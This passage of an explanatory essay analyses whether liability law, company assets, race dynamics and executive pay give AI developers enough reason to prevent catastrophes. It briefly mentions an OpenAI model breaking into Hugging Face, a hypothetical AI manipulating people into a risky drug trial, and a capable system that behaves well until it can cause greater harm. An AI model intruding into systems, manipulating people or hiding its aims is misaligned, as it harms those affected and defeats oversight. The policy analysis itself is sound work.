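The differences between developers therefore matter a lot for a disaster like Katrina but very little for a pandemic. Doubling the large group's assets to $1 trillion would still leave about 94% of the pandemic's cost unpaid.

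Damages for deaths could also exceed any developer's assets, even if property losses were much smaller. If courts awarded only $1 million for each death, an accident that killed a million people would lead to claims of $1 trillion.

Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that liability could also fail after a smaller catastrophe if the courts stopped working. Greater assets or a larger insurance policy would not help in either case. The people running the company would also die in an extinction, which gives them a personal reason for caution, but the law adds nothing to it. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, which Friedman cites, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event was 5%.

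### When preventing small harms also prevents large ones

A developer that expects to pay for ordinary accidents has a reason to prevent them, and some of the same precautions would make a catastrophe less likely. For example, a secure test environment can stop a model from breaking into another company's systems today, and might contain a much more dangerous model later. But screening requests for information about deadly viruses would do little to prevent ordinary hacking or fraud.

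Suppose that each year the independent company has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion cyberattack and a 0.1% chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic. It would certainly be held liable for either, but it considers only what it could have to pay, which is at most $131 billion. It can buy precautions that halve either chance or both.

| What the precaution halves | Company's expected saving per year | Everyone's expected saving per year |
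|---|---|---|
| Chance of the cyberattack | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of the pandemic | $66 million | $8 billion |
| Both chances | $116 million | $8.05 billion |

If each precaution costs $100 million a year, the company buys only the one that halves the chances of both the pandemic and a cyberattack. It refuses the one that protects against the pandemic alone, even though its total benefit to everyone is eighty times its cost. The public gets protection from the pandemic because the precaution the company buys also makes cyberattacks less likely.

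Small accidents may also reveal a fault that could later cause a large accident. Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit people for a risky drug trial and manipulates them into joining. The injured participants could sue, and the developer would have to correct the system. But Weil points out that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do something much more harmful, so there would be no small accidents to learn from.

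Liability for smaller harms could lead developers to learn less about the large ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that under a negligence rule, a company might avoid investigating or recording a danger because victims could later use its records against it. They suggest that legislators could require these investigations or treat them as evidence of care.

### Why courts might not make developers pay

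All of this assumes that a developer has to pay for the harm it causes until its money runs out. In practice, victims might lose in court even when the developer could pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues think American law could plausibly make a developer liable if a computer worm written by its model escaped during a careless test, if the model hacked bank accounts while trying to make money, or if it helped a criminal because it lacked reasonable safeguards. But they acknowledge that when they wrote, courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models.

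Victims would first have to trace their loss to a particular developer. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that a criminal used AI, let alone which model. Even OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model had broken into Hugging Face. Other companies may have modified the model or supplied the tools it used, and each could blame the others.

Under negligence law, victims would have to show that the developer took too little care. Weil argues that a developer that had done the usual tests would probably not be liable if a user got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards might fail. He compares this to a road accident, after which a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer followed normal practice without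 asking whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood system.

Strict liability would avoid this problem, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to extend it to new activities. Courts also rarely apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to a manufacturer once it has sold a dangerous object.

Courts may also excuse a developer that could not have foreseen a criminal's misuse of its model. Developers' own warnings would weaken that defense. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could help people pursue dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail, EconoTimes reports. It would therefore struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and Weil notes that Congress gave them broad protection in 2005. Illinois legislators considered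 a liability shield for AI developers in 2026 but did not pass it.

Courts might be more cautious about awarding damages after a very large disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous bill unfair or bad for society.

OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT played a role in suicides and mass shootings (SiliconANGLE, 2026). New cases like these could clarify the law, but perhaps slowly, because most American injury claims settle, which leaves later courts without a ruling to follow.

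These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that developers' limited assets are the main problem for small harms. Suppose victims have a 20% chance of winning. A developer with $131 billion then expects to pay $200 million for a $1 billion cyberattack, and would expect to pay the same if it had more money. For a $16 trillion pandemic, it expects to pay about $26 billion, or less than 0.2% of the harm. If victims were certain to win, the developer would pay the full cost of the cyberattack but only 0.8% of the cost of the pandemic. Better liability law could therefore close most of the gap between the harm and the expected payment for smaller harms, but very little of it for the largest ones.

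### What else a developer could lose

A disaster would cost a developer's owners a lot even if no court made the developer pay. Customers might leave and regulators might close the business. Market value is a useful measure of what the owners would lose, although none of it would go to victims. At Anthropic's November share price, its owners had about $1.7 trillion at stake, thirteen times the company's cash before the IPO.

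This is a strong objection to any argument based on cash alone. In the example of the three precautions, owners with $1.7 trillion at stake would save an expected $850 million a year by halving the risk of the pandemic, so they would spend $100 million to do it. They would still refuse to spend $1 billion, although halving the risk would be worth $8 billion to everyone together.

The launch example gives a similar result. With $1.7 trillion at stake, the owners would call off the launch if the chance of disaster were above about 1.2%, instead of one in six. For society as a whole, the product is worth the risk only if the chance is below about 0.4%. Franchise value removes most of the gap between the owners and the public, but at the example's 1% risk the owners would still launch a product that isn't worth the risk to society.

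The owners may also have less to lose than the share price suggests. They lose little if nobody can trace the harm to their model, or if the company is very young or already failing.

Customers may also penalize developers for being cautious. They have a reason to avoid a model that damages their own business, but much less reason to avoid one that endangers strangers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The owners would bear that loss immediately, whereas a disaster might never happen.

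Developers may also misjudge the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release their models may be the ones that most underestimate the risk. The prospect of losing $1.7 trillion does little to restrain owners who mistakenly think the chance of losing it is one in a million.

Regulators can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, regardless of what the developer owns or how safe it thinks its model is. Partly for that reason, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. But regulators need to know which precautions to require, and Friedman doubts that they can keep up with the technology. His example is a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous.

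## How a race for a large prize changes the risk each developer accepts

Owners with $1.7 trillion at stake have a strong reason to prevent disasters, but they can prevent only those their own company would cause. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, owners who hold back may lose the market without making anyone much safer.

### A prize that goes mostly to the winner

In a winner-take-all race, the first developer to finish gets nearly all the profit. The others get almost nothing, whether they finish a month or three years late. Their reward stops falling once they have lost, so the payoff is convex even for a company that has no debts and whose owners would pay for all the harm it did.

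Suppose a rival will finish in 24 months. A developer using a careful method would take 26 months and be sure to lose. A riskier method would take either 20 or 40 months, with equal probability. It is slower on average but wins half the time, so the developer prefers it. A developer that could finish carefully in 22 months would have no reason to gamble, so the incentive is strongest for developers that are behind.

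### When holding back removes little danger

A race can also make a leading developer reckless if its rival would create the same danger anyway. Suppose two equally good developers compete for a prize of 1,000, and a disaster would cost each of them 1,000, paid in full by its owners. The chance of a disaster is 1% if both are careful and 20% if at least one rushes. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of winning. The table shows one developer's expected result.

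| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 485 | −120 |
| Developer rushes | 520 | 200 |

The developer does better by rushing, whether its rival rushes or is careful. The same is true of the rival, so both rush and get 200 each, although they would get 485 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies. A developer with no rival would be careful, because it would get 980 that way and 600 by rushing.

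A greater danger only partly changes the result. If rushing carried a 60% chance of disaster, a developer would be careful as long as its rival was. But if the rival rushed, the developer would rush too, because it would expect to lose 400 by rushing and 560 by being careful.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's interest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) It argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, if rushing would make a careful rival rush too, the developer is choosing between 485 and 200.

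### Polborn's model of the least careful developer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest between any number of developers, each of which can restrict its system to many different degrees. Looser restrictions make a system stronger, but loosening them past a point that nobody knows in advance causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least careful developer. Each developer's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if it survives but loses the contest, and π if it survives and wins. The value of π can differ between developers.

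If there is no catastrophe, a developer whose system has strength x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of every developer's x^α. A higher α makes a small advantage count for more. A system 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time if α is 3 and 95% of the time if α is 30.

Polborn looks for equilibria, in which no developer would want to change its choice if the others kept theirs. Leaving aside random choices, all the developers are equally reckless in any equilibrium, because one that was more careful than the rest would lose some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. How reckless they are depends only on the developer that values winning most. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if α is high enough, even if every developer cares far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

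The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. It uses Polborn's example, in which risk rises in proportion to looseness and π is 0.1.

| Number of developers | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

A race between two developers is the worst case, because with more of them a small gain in strength is less likely to beat all the others, so each has less reason to take the extra risk. Adding developers helps less than Polborn's formula suggests, though. The formula gives 2.6% and 21% for ten developers, but it accounts only for small changes in restrictions. At those levels, any of the ten would gain by loosening its restrictions a lot.

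### Whether more competitors make the race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper co-written by Polborn, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of doom but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes doom more likely.

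In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they expect to lose but race anyway, as in the example with a 60% chance of disaster. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but above the critical number it makes the race more dangerous.

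The two models describe different choices. In Polborn's model, the only drawback of restrictions is lost competitive strength, and a new developer takes no resources from the others. In the later model, the firms share a fixed pool of resources. It is hard to say which model is closer to the AI industry, where a new company may attract investors who would not have backed the existing ones.

Extra competition can still help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances, and the Harris School's account adds that it could encourage private firms to be more careful. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can have a similar effect on its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms release systems too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience.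 Waiting can reduce the danger only if the first release is survivable.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last decision in a race between two players, described as sovereign states. Each can deploy AGI now or let the other do so. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π (Polborn uses π for the prize). If it is safe, the AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader, who deployed it, keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, each player loses D.

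- Leader's expected payoff: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower's expected payoff: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), a player deploys whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is 90 and deployment is safe nine times in ten.

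| AGI must be worth at least | If D is 5,000 | If D is 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| For a player to deploy before its rival | 100 | 100 |
| For the leader to break even | 656 | 5,656 |
| For both players together to break even | 1,211 | 11,211 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the suicide region. There, a player deploys even though it expects to lose, because it would lose more as the follower. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger but does not make any player delay deployment.

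Tan then adds a liability that only the leader would pay if its system proved unsafe, and concludes that this liability must be at least 2D. D is one player's loss, so 2D is the total loss to the two players, not a punitive doubling of the harm. The leader would suffer its own loss even if it waited, so that loss doesn't affect its decision. The leader therefore has to be charged for its own loss as well as its rival's.

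In the example, a liability of 2D, or 10,000, would stop deployment until AGI was worth 1,211, the point at which the players jointly break even. A liability of D, or 5,000, would raise the threshold to 656, the top of the suicide region as Tan first defines it. Tan needs 2D because he also wants the leader to take account of its rival's loss. With five players who each lost D, the liability would have to be 5D, and it would also have to include any harm to the rest of the world.

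The result also depends on the winner taking everything. If the follower kept a fifth of the market, a liability of about 5,640 would be enough, and if it kept about 46%, none would be needed. The AI market does not yet look like a winner-take-all race, since investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each in November 2026. Investors may expect several winners, or may think each company has a chance at a much larger prize.

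The most important assumption is that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. If the rival would also wait, D counts in full and the player should wait unless AGI is worth at least 656. A player that thinks its rival is more dangerous has a further reason to hurry. If the rival's system had only an 80% chance of being safe, the player would deploy even an AGI worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, because each player may believe it is the safer one.

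Tan wants players to post the money before they deploy, because nobody could collect it after human extinction. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. But in his equation, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. If an uncertified player were certain to forfeit the money, 1,000 would deter it as much as 10,000 does in the equation. Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D for a global catastrophe, and developers' limited assets would keep their deposits far below that. But he argues that a smaller deposit would still make players wait for a higher V.

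### When rivals can respond to each other

Tan's players make one final decision, whereas real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's system gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without government intervention. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

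Greater danger can therefore deter racing, contrary to Tan's result, if each firm can see what the other is doing and slow down in return. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can gain a bigger lead before its rival notices. AI companies could hide progress this way, since they often use new models internally before releasing them.

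Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow down only partly and the benefit would be much smaller.

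These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that the prize makes real companies hurry.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Company leaders began to call for a slowdown after the breach of Hugging Face in July. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had made OpenAI pause its model training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported his call.

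These calls are consistent with the race models. In the first table, each developer would rush without a rule, but would welcome one that made both careful, because it would raise its own expected result from 200 to 485. A chief executive can therefore sincerely ask for limits on the pace of development while developing as fast as possible. Such a request could also be self-serving, and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could protect established firms from competition.

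The first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not limit the speed of development. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Audits can still make each system safer, but in Gan's model they don't reduce what a company gains from speeding up.

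### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. He called the delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no particular incident had prompted it, and he still rejected a full pause, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

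In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic would therefore give up 14 to 21 days of its own schedule for each day the world gains. The race models predict roughly this result when one company slows down alone, although the estimate comes from a forecasting model and nobody has observed the effect.

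Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for AI capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put a 14-day wait into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

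The delay set Anthropic back and no law required it, which is some evidence that competition doesn't force developers to move as fast as they can at every moment. The estimate of 2 to 3 days may also understate the benefit, because it measures time and not safety. Six weeks of security work could make the next model less dangerous without postponing anything.

But a company may slow down for its own benefit, so the delay doesn't show that the incentive to race is weak. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from thieves and competitors, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. After its share offering that month, the company could also afford to wait more easily than a start-up running out of money. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much business it expected to lose, so outsiders can't infer from the delay how large a sacrifice it would make for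 safety.

A more informative test would be whether Anthropic delays again when a rival is ahead, and whether its rivals slow down in response. The companies would need a way to check each other's progress. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of case-by-case decisions.

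## Equity, pay and motives inside AI companies

How much a six-week delay costs the people who order it depends on what they own. At Anthropic, they mostly own shares.

### What founders and chief executives hold

Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of the company's seven co-founders owns about 1.4% of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had about 240.6 million shares at the end of September. Those shares were worth about $23 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading, so a 1% change in the share price changes his wealth by about $230 million.

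Amodei's salary, which rose to $1.4 million in July (Gerut 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*), is tiny by comparison. In 2026 he also received about 1.4 million stock options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are shares he receives in instalments over several years if he stays. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* ranks his 2025 pay in the middle of the range for technology chief executives, but a comparison of yearly pay leaves out nearly everything he stands to gain or lose.

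Anthropic's founders have not yet taken much money out through the stock market. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in its IPO, for about $2 billion. Even if the founders had sold all of those, they would have kept more than 98% of their own holdings. By contrast, the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out large sums before the banks collapsed. But the IPO figures don't cover any earlier private sales, and founders of a listed company can sell more over time.

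Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX, which owns xAI, is more convex. In the months before its IPO, SpaceX gave him two awards totaling 1.3 billion restricted shares. Gerut reports that both depend on the company reaching market value targets. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other data centers in space. Together, the awards could be worth $650 billion or more.

An award like this can reward a bad gamble, depending on how many shares the executive already owns. Suppose an executive will receive $50 billion if a company reaches a value of $3 trillion. A safe plan will bring it to $2.5 trillion. A risky plan has a 40% chance of bringing it to $3.5 trillion and a 60% chance of leaving it at $1 trillion, for an average of $2 trillion. An executive who already owns 1% of the shares expects $25 billion from the safe plan and $40 billion from the risky one. An executive who owns 20% expects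 $500 billion from the safe plan and $420 billion from the risky one. A large shareholding can therefore deter an executive with a convex award from taking gambles, but only those that are bad for shareholders.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI without owning shares in it. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, quotes his response to the prospect of a falling share price: "then it falls". His lack of shares is some evidence against the view that pay explains the AI race, because OpenAI has competed hard with companies whose leaders own billions of dollars in shares. OpenAI's investors do want a return, however, and a chief executive can also want power, fame or the success of the project.

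### Arrangements that could weaken the profit motive

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures meant to stop profit from deciding everything. At Anthropic, the main one is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the Trust have made up a majority of the board since April 2026.

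Trustees who own no shares have no financial reason to gamble for a higher share price. They also lose no money if the company causes a disaster, so the arrangement relies on their judgment and on what managers tell them. The four current trustees of Anthropic's Trust include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

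The founders also jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders' share has no right to profits, and it lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the group that holds it. The share protects the founders from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want faster growth.

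Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty gives directors a legal reason to accept lower profits for safety, but does not specify how much lower. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it. Even if some did, the shares rose 17% on their first day.

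Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus calls these pledges voluntary and revocable. It also reports that founders could give away 98% of their shares and still help control the special share. A founder who kept 20% of $23 billion would have nearly $5 billion.

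The pledge also reduces a founder's gains and losses in the same proportion. A gamble that makes the founder $100 million on average before the pledge makes $20 million afterwards, so it is still worth taking. A founder who cares about the charities may even be as keen as before for the share price to rise.

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and notes that only the Foundation appoints the board. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

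Charitable ownership changes who benefits from the profits but not the shape of the payoff. Limited liability protects the OpenAI Foundation like any other shareholder, and a higher share price gives it more to spend on good causes. The Foundation also has a lot to lose, which should make it cautious about disasters that would bankrupt OpenAI. But the other owners hold about three-quarters of the company and have no charitable purpose to weigh against profit.

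OpenAI used to have a more direct restraint, a cap on investors' returns. When it first took outside investment in 2019, it limited its earliest investors to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor put in $10 million, so their returns were capped at $1 billion. A safe plan would return $1 billion, and a risky plan would return $3 billion or nothing, at even odds. With the cap, the risky plan is worth $500 million on average, so the investor prefers the safe one. Without the cap, the risky plan is worth $1.5 billion on average, more than the safe one. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 reorganisation, when investors received ordinary shares. A cap has no effect, however, while investors' returns are far below it, which is when they might most want to gamble.

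OpenAI might also share its profits with the public. It could give the US government a 5% stake, according to a July report (Deutscher, 2026). This would partly compensate taxpayers for the risks they bear, but it would also give the government a financial reason to go easy on a company it regulates.

### Whether to delay a release

Suppose a company worth $1.7 trillion tests a new model and finds that it gives useful advice on making a deadly virus. Its engineers estimate that releasing the model now has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that does $16 trillion in damage and makes the company's shares worthless. Three more months of work would halve that chance, but the company would lose customers to rivals, reducing its value by 1%.

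The table shows what different people would gain or lose from the delay. It assumes that the pandemic would cut the value of a pension fund's other investments by 10%, and leaves out what customers lose by waiting and any damages that victims could collect.

| | Cost of delay | Expected saving from lower risk | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with $23 billion in shares | $230 million | $115 million | −$115 million |
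| Safety researcher with $5 million in shares | $50,000 | $25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Investor with $1 billion in shares and nothing else | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| Pension fund with $1 billion in shares and $500 billion elsewhere | $10 million | $255 million | +$245 million |
| The public | 0 | $80 billion | +$80 billion |

Releasing the model now would cost the founder, the researcher and the first investor each 0.5% of their shares' value. Delaying it would cost them more, so their shares give all three the same reason to release now. They would prefer the delay only if it cost the company less than 0.5% of its value.

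The researcher probably took the job to prevent disasters, and $25,000 may not matter much to someone with $5 million. Objecting too strongly could cost far more. If $3 million of the shares have not yet vested, a researcher who resigned in protest would lose all $3 million. Paying risk assessors in cash would remove this pressure, though they could still fear losing their jobs.

The pension fund has a strong financial reason to want the delay, because a pandemic would damage everything else it owns. But it could do little to secure one at Anthropic, since public shareholders together have at most 49.9% of the votes.

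Anthropic's six-week delay is the nearest real case, although it postponed training instead of a release and did not follow a worrying test. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That rise would add about $1.6 billion to a holding of $23 billion. Investors may have thought that better security was worth more than six weeks. But there were also rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence that caution benefits shareholders.

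The delay did take staff and money. Anthropic is moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. It also still has to pay rent. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, six weeks would cost almost $5 billion, although the company can use many of the same computers to serve existing customers.

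In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, it did slow down slightly on its own. A company about to sell shares has a reason to sound like an ordinary business, so the prospectus may have understated how cautious its leaders were prepared to be. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A long extension would be better evidence of how much its leaders will give up for safety.

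### The leaders would die too

The pandemic in the example would leave most people alive. But human extinction would kill the founder, the researcher and the investors too, so it seems they could not shift this loss onto others. This is the main objection to explaining extinction risk by incentives. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligent AI, and its online supplement *Making Sense of the Death Race* discusses this objection at length.

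Some leaders surely think the risk is low, but others have given high estimates. The supplement quotes Amodei as putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10% to 25%, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The supplement suggests that some leaders accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting to die. It also describes engineers who harmed themselves through optimism, such as Max Valier, a rocket pioneer killed by his own engine in 1930. The supplement acknowledges that these explanations are guesses about what people privately believe.

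Leaders may also expect to gain much more from success than other people do, though everyone would lose the same thing in an extinction. If an ordinary life is worth 1 and death is worth 0, a leader who expects success to make life worth 1.25 would accept up to a 20% chance of dying for it. Someone who expects success to make life worth only 1.01 would accept a chance of about 1%.

Other leaders think, like the players in the race models, that stopping wouldn't prevent the danger or that a rival would be more dangerous. If the chance of extinction is 10% and would still be 9% without their company, carrying on adds only one percentage point to their own risk of death. Musk said in 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that it was happening whether he took part or not.

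Finally, even a founder who would die in an extinction bears only a small part of the loss. Suppose a delay would cost the founder $230 million and reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If the founder values their own survival at $50 billion, the lower risk is worth only $50 million to them, so a purely selfish founder would refuse the delay. But if we value each of the world's 8 billion lives at just $1 million, the same reduction in risk is worth $8 trillion.

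This reply works only if the founder is almost completely selfish. Someone who valued each stranger's life at about $23 would choose the delay, and most people care far more than that about their own children alone. Greed therefore poorly explains why someone would knowingly accept a risk of extinction. A better explanation is that they believe the risk is small or that stopping would hardly reduce it. The supplement similarly describes explanations based on selfish incentives as partly true but overdone.

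The incentive argument is much stronger for a disaster that kills many people but not everyone. If Anthropic caused one and its shares lost 99% of their value, Amodei would still have about $230 million.

### Evidence from other industries

The studies that link pay to risk cover banks, polluting factories and large listed companies, and even there the evidence is mixed. The claim that pay affects safety decisions at AI developers relies on an imperfect analogy with those industries. AI developers also attract people who say they joined because of AI's dangers, and Altman has no shares in OpenAI.

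Employees who do the same job at an AI company may own very different amounts of its stock because they joined at different times. Anthropic sold shares to investors for $58.90 each in the spring, and they closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading in November, so a grant worth $1 million at the spring price had risen to about $1.65 million. If employees with more valuable holdings were less likely to recommend delaying a model, that would be fairly direct evidence that shares affect safety decisions. Researchers would need confidential records to find out, and they would have to allow for the greater seniority of people who joined early. Comparing a handful of AI companies would not show much, because they differ in so many ways besides pay, and comparing Anthropic's founders wouldn't help because the company pays them equally.

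## Pay designs that make managers share large losses

A manager who owns shares gets part of the company's profits but doesn't have to pay any of its unpaid debts. The company can make the manager share the losses on those debts by also making the manager one of its creditors. This kind of pay, which economists call inside debt, is usually an unfunded pension or deferred salary that the company promises to pay years later. If the company fails first, the manager has to claim the money alongside its other unsecured creditors and may get little of it.

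### How inside debt changes a manager's choice

The company in the earlier example owes 80 and has two projects. The safe one leaves it worth 100, and the risky one leaves it worth either 150 or 40, at even odds.

| What the manager owns | Safe project | Risky project, average | Manager prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the shares | 0.20 | 0.35 | Risky |
| 1% of the debt | 0.80 | 0.60 | Safe |
| 1% of both | 1.00 | 0.95 | Safe |

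A manager who owns 1% of the shares and 1% of the debt gets 1% of whatever the company is worth, and so gains nothing by moving losses from shareholders to lenders. Sundaram and Yermack (2005) express this in terms of options in *Pay Me Later*. If a manager owns a fraction α of the shares and β of the debt, the effect of higher volatility on the manager's wealth is proportional to α − β, so volatility hurts a manager who owns a larger fraction of the debt than of the shares. Because the risky project here also destroys value, a manager with 1% of the shares would reject it if he or she owned more than 0.75% of the debt.

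With the safe project, a manager who owns the same fraction of this company's debt and shares has four times as much money in debt as in shares. Few managers hold nearly that much debt relative to their shares. When Jack Welch retired from General Electric, the company owed him $170 million in pension and deferred pay. But in the nine years that Sundaram and Yermack's figures cover, his inside debt was never worth more than 27% of his shares and options.

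Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, argue that paying managers with company debt works better than paying them a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy, because the debt's value depends on how much is left in bankruptcy as well as on whether bankruptcy occurs. A manager would lose the bonus whether bondholders recovered 80 cents on the dollar or 10 (Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's news site).

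The difference matters most when a company is already failing. The failing company described earlier owes 80 and will be worth 70 if it is careful. If it gambles, it has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth 20. A manager with a solvency bonus gets nothing by being careful and has a 10% chance of the bonus by gambling, so the bonus encourages the gamble. A manager who holds 1% of the debt gets 0.70 by being careful and an average of 0.26 by gambling.

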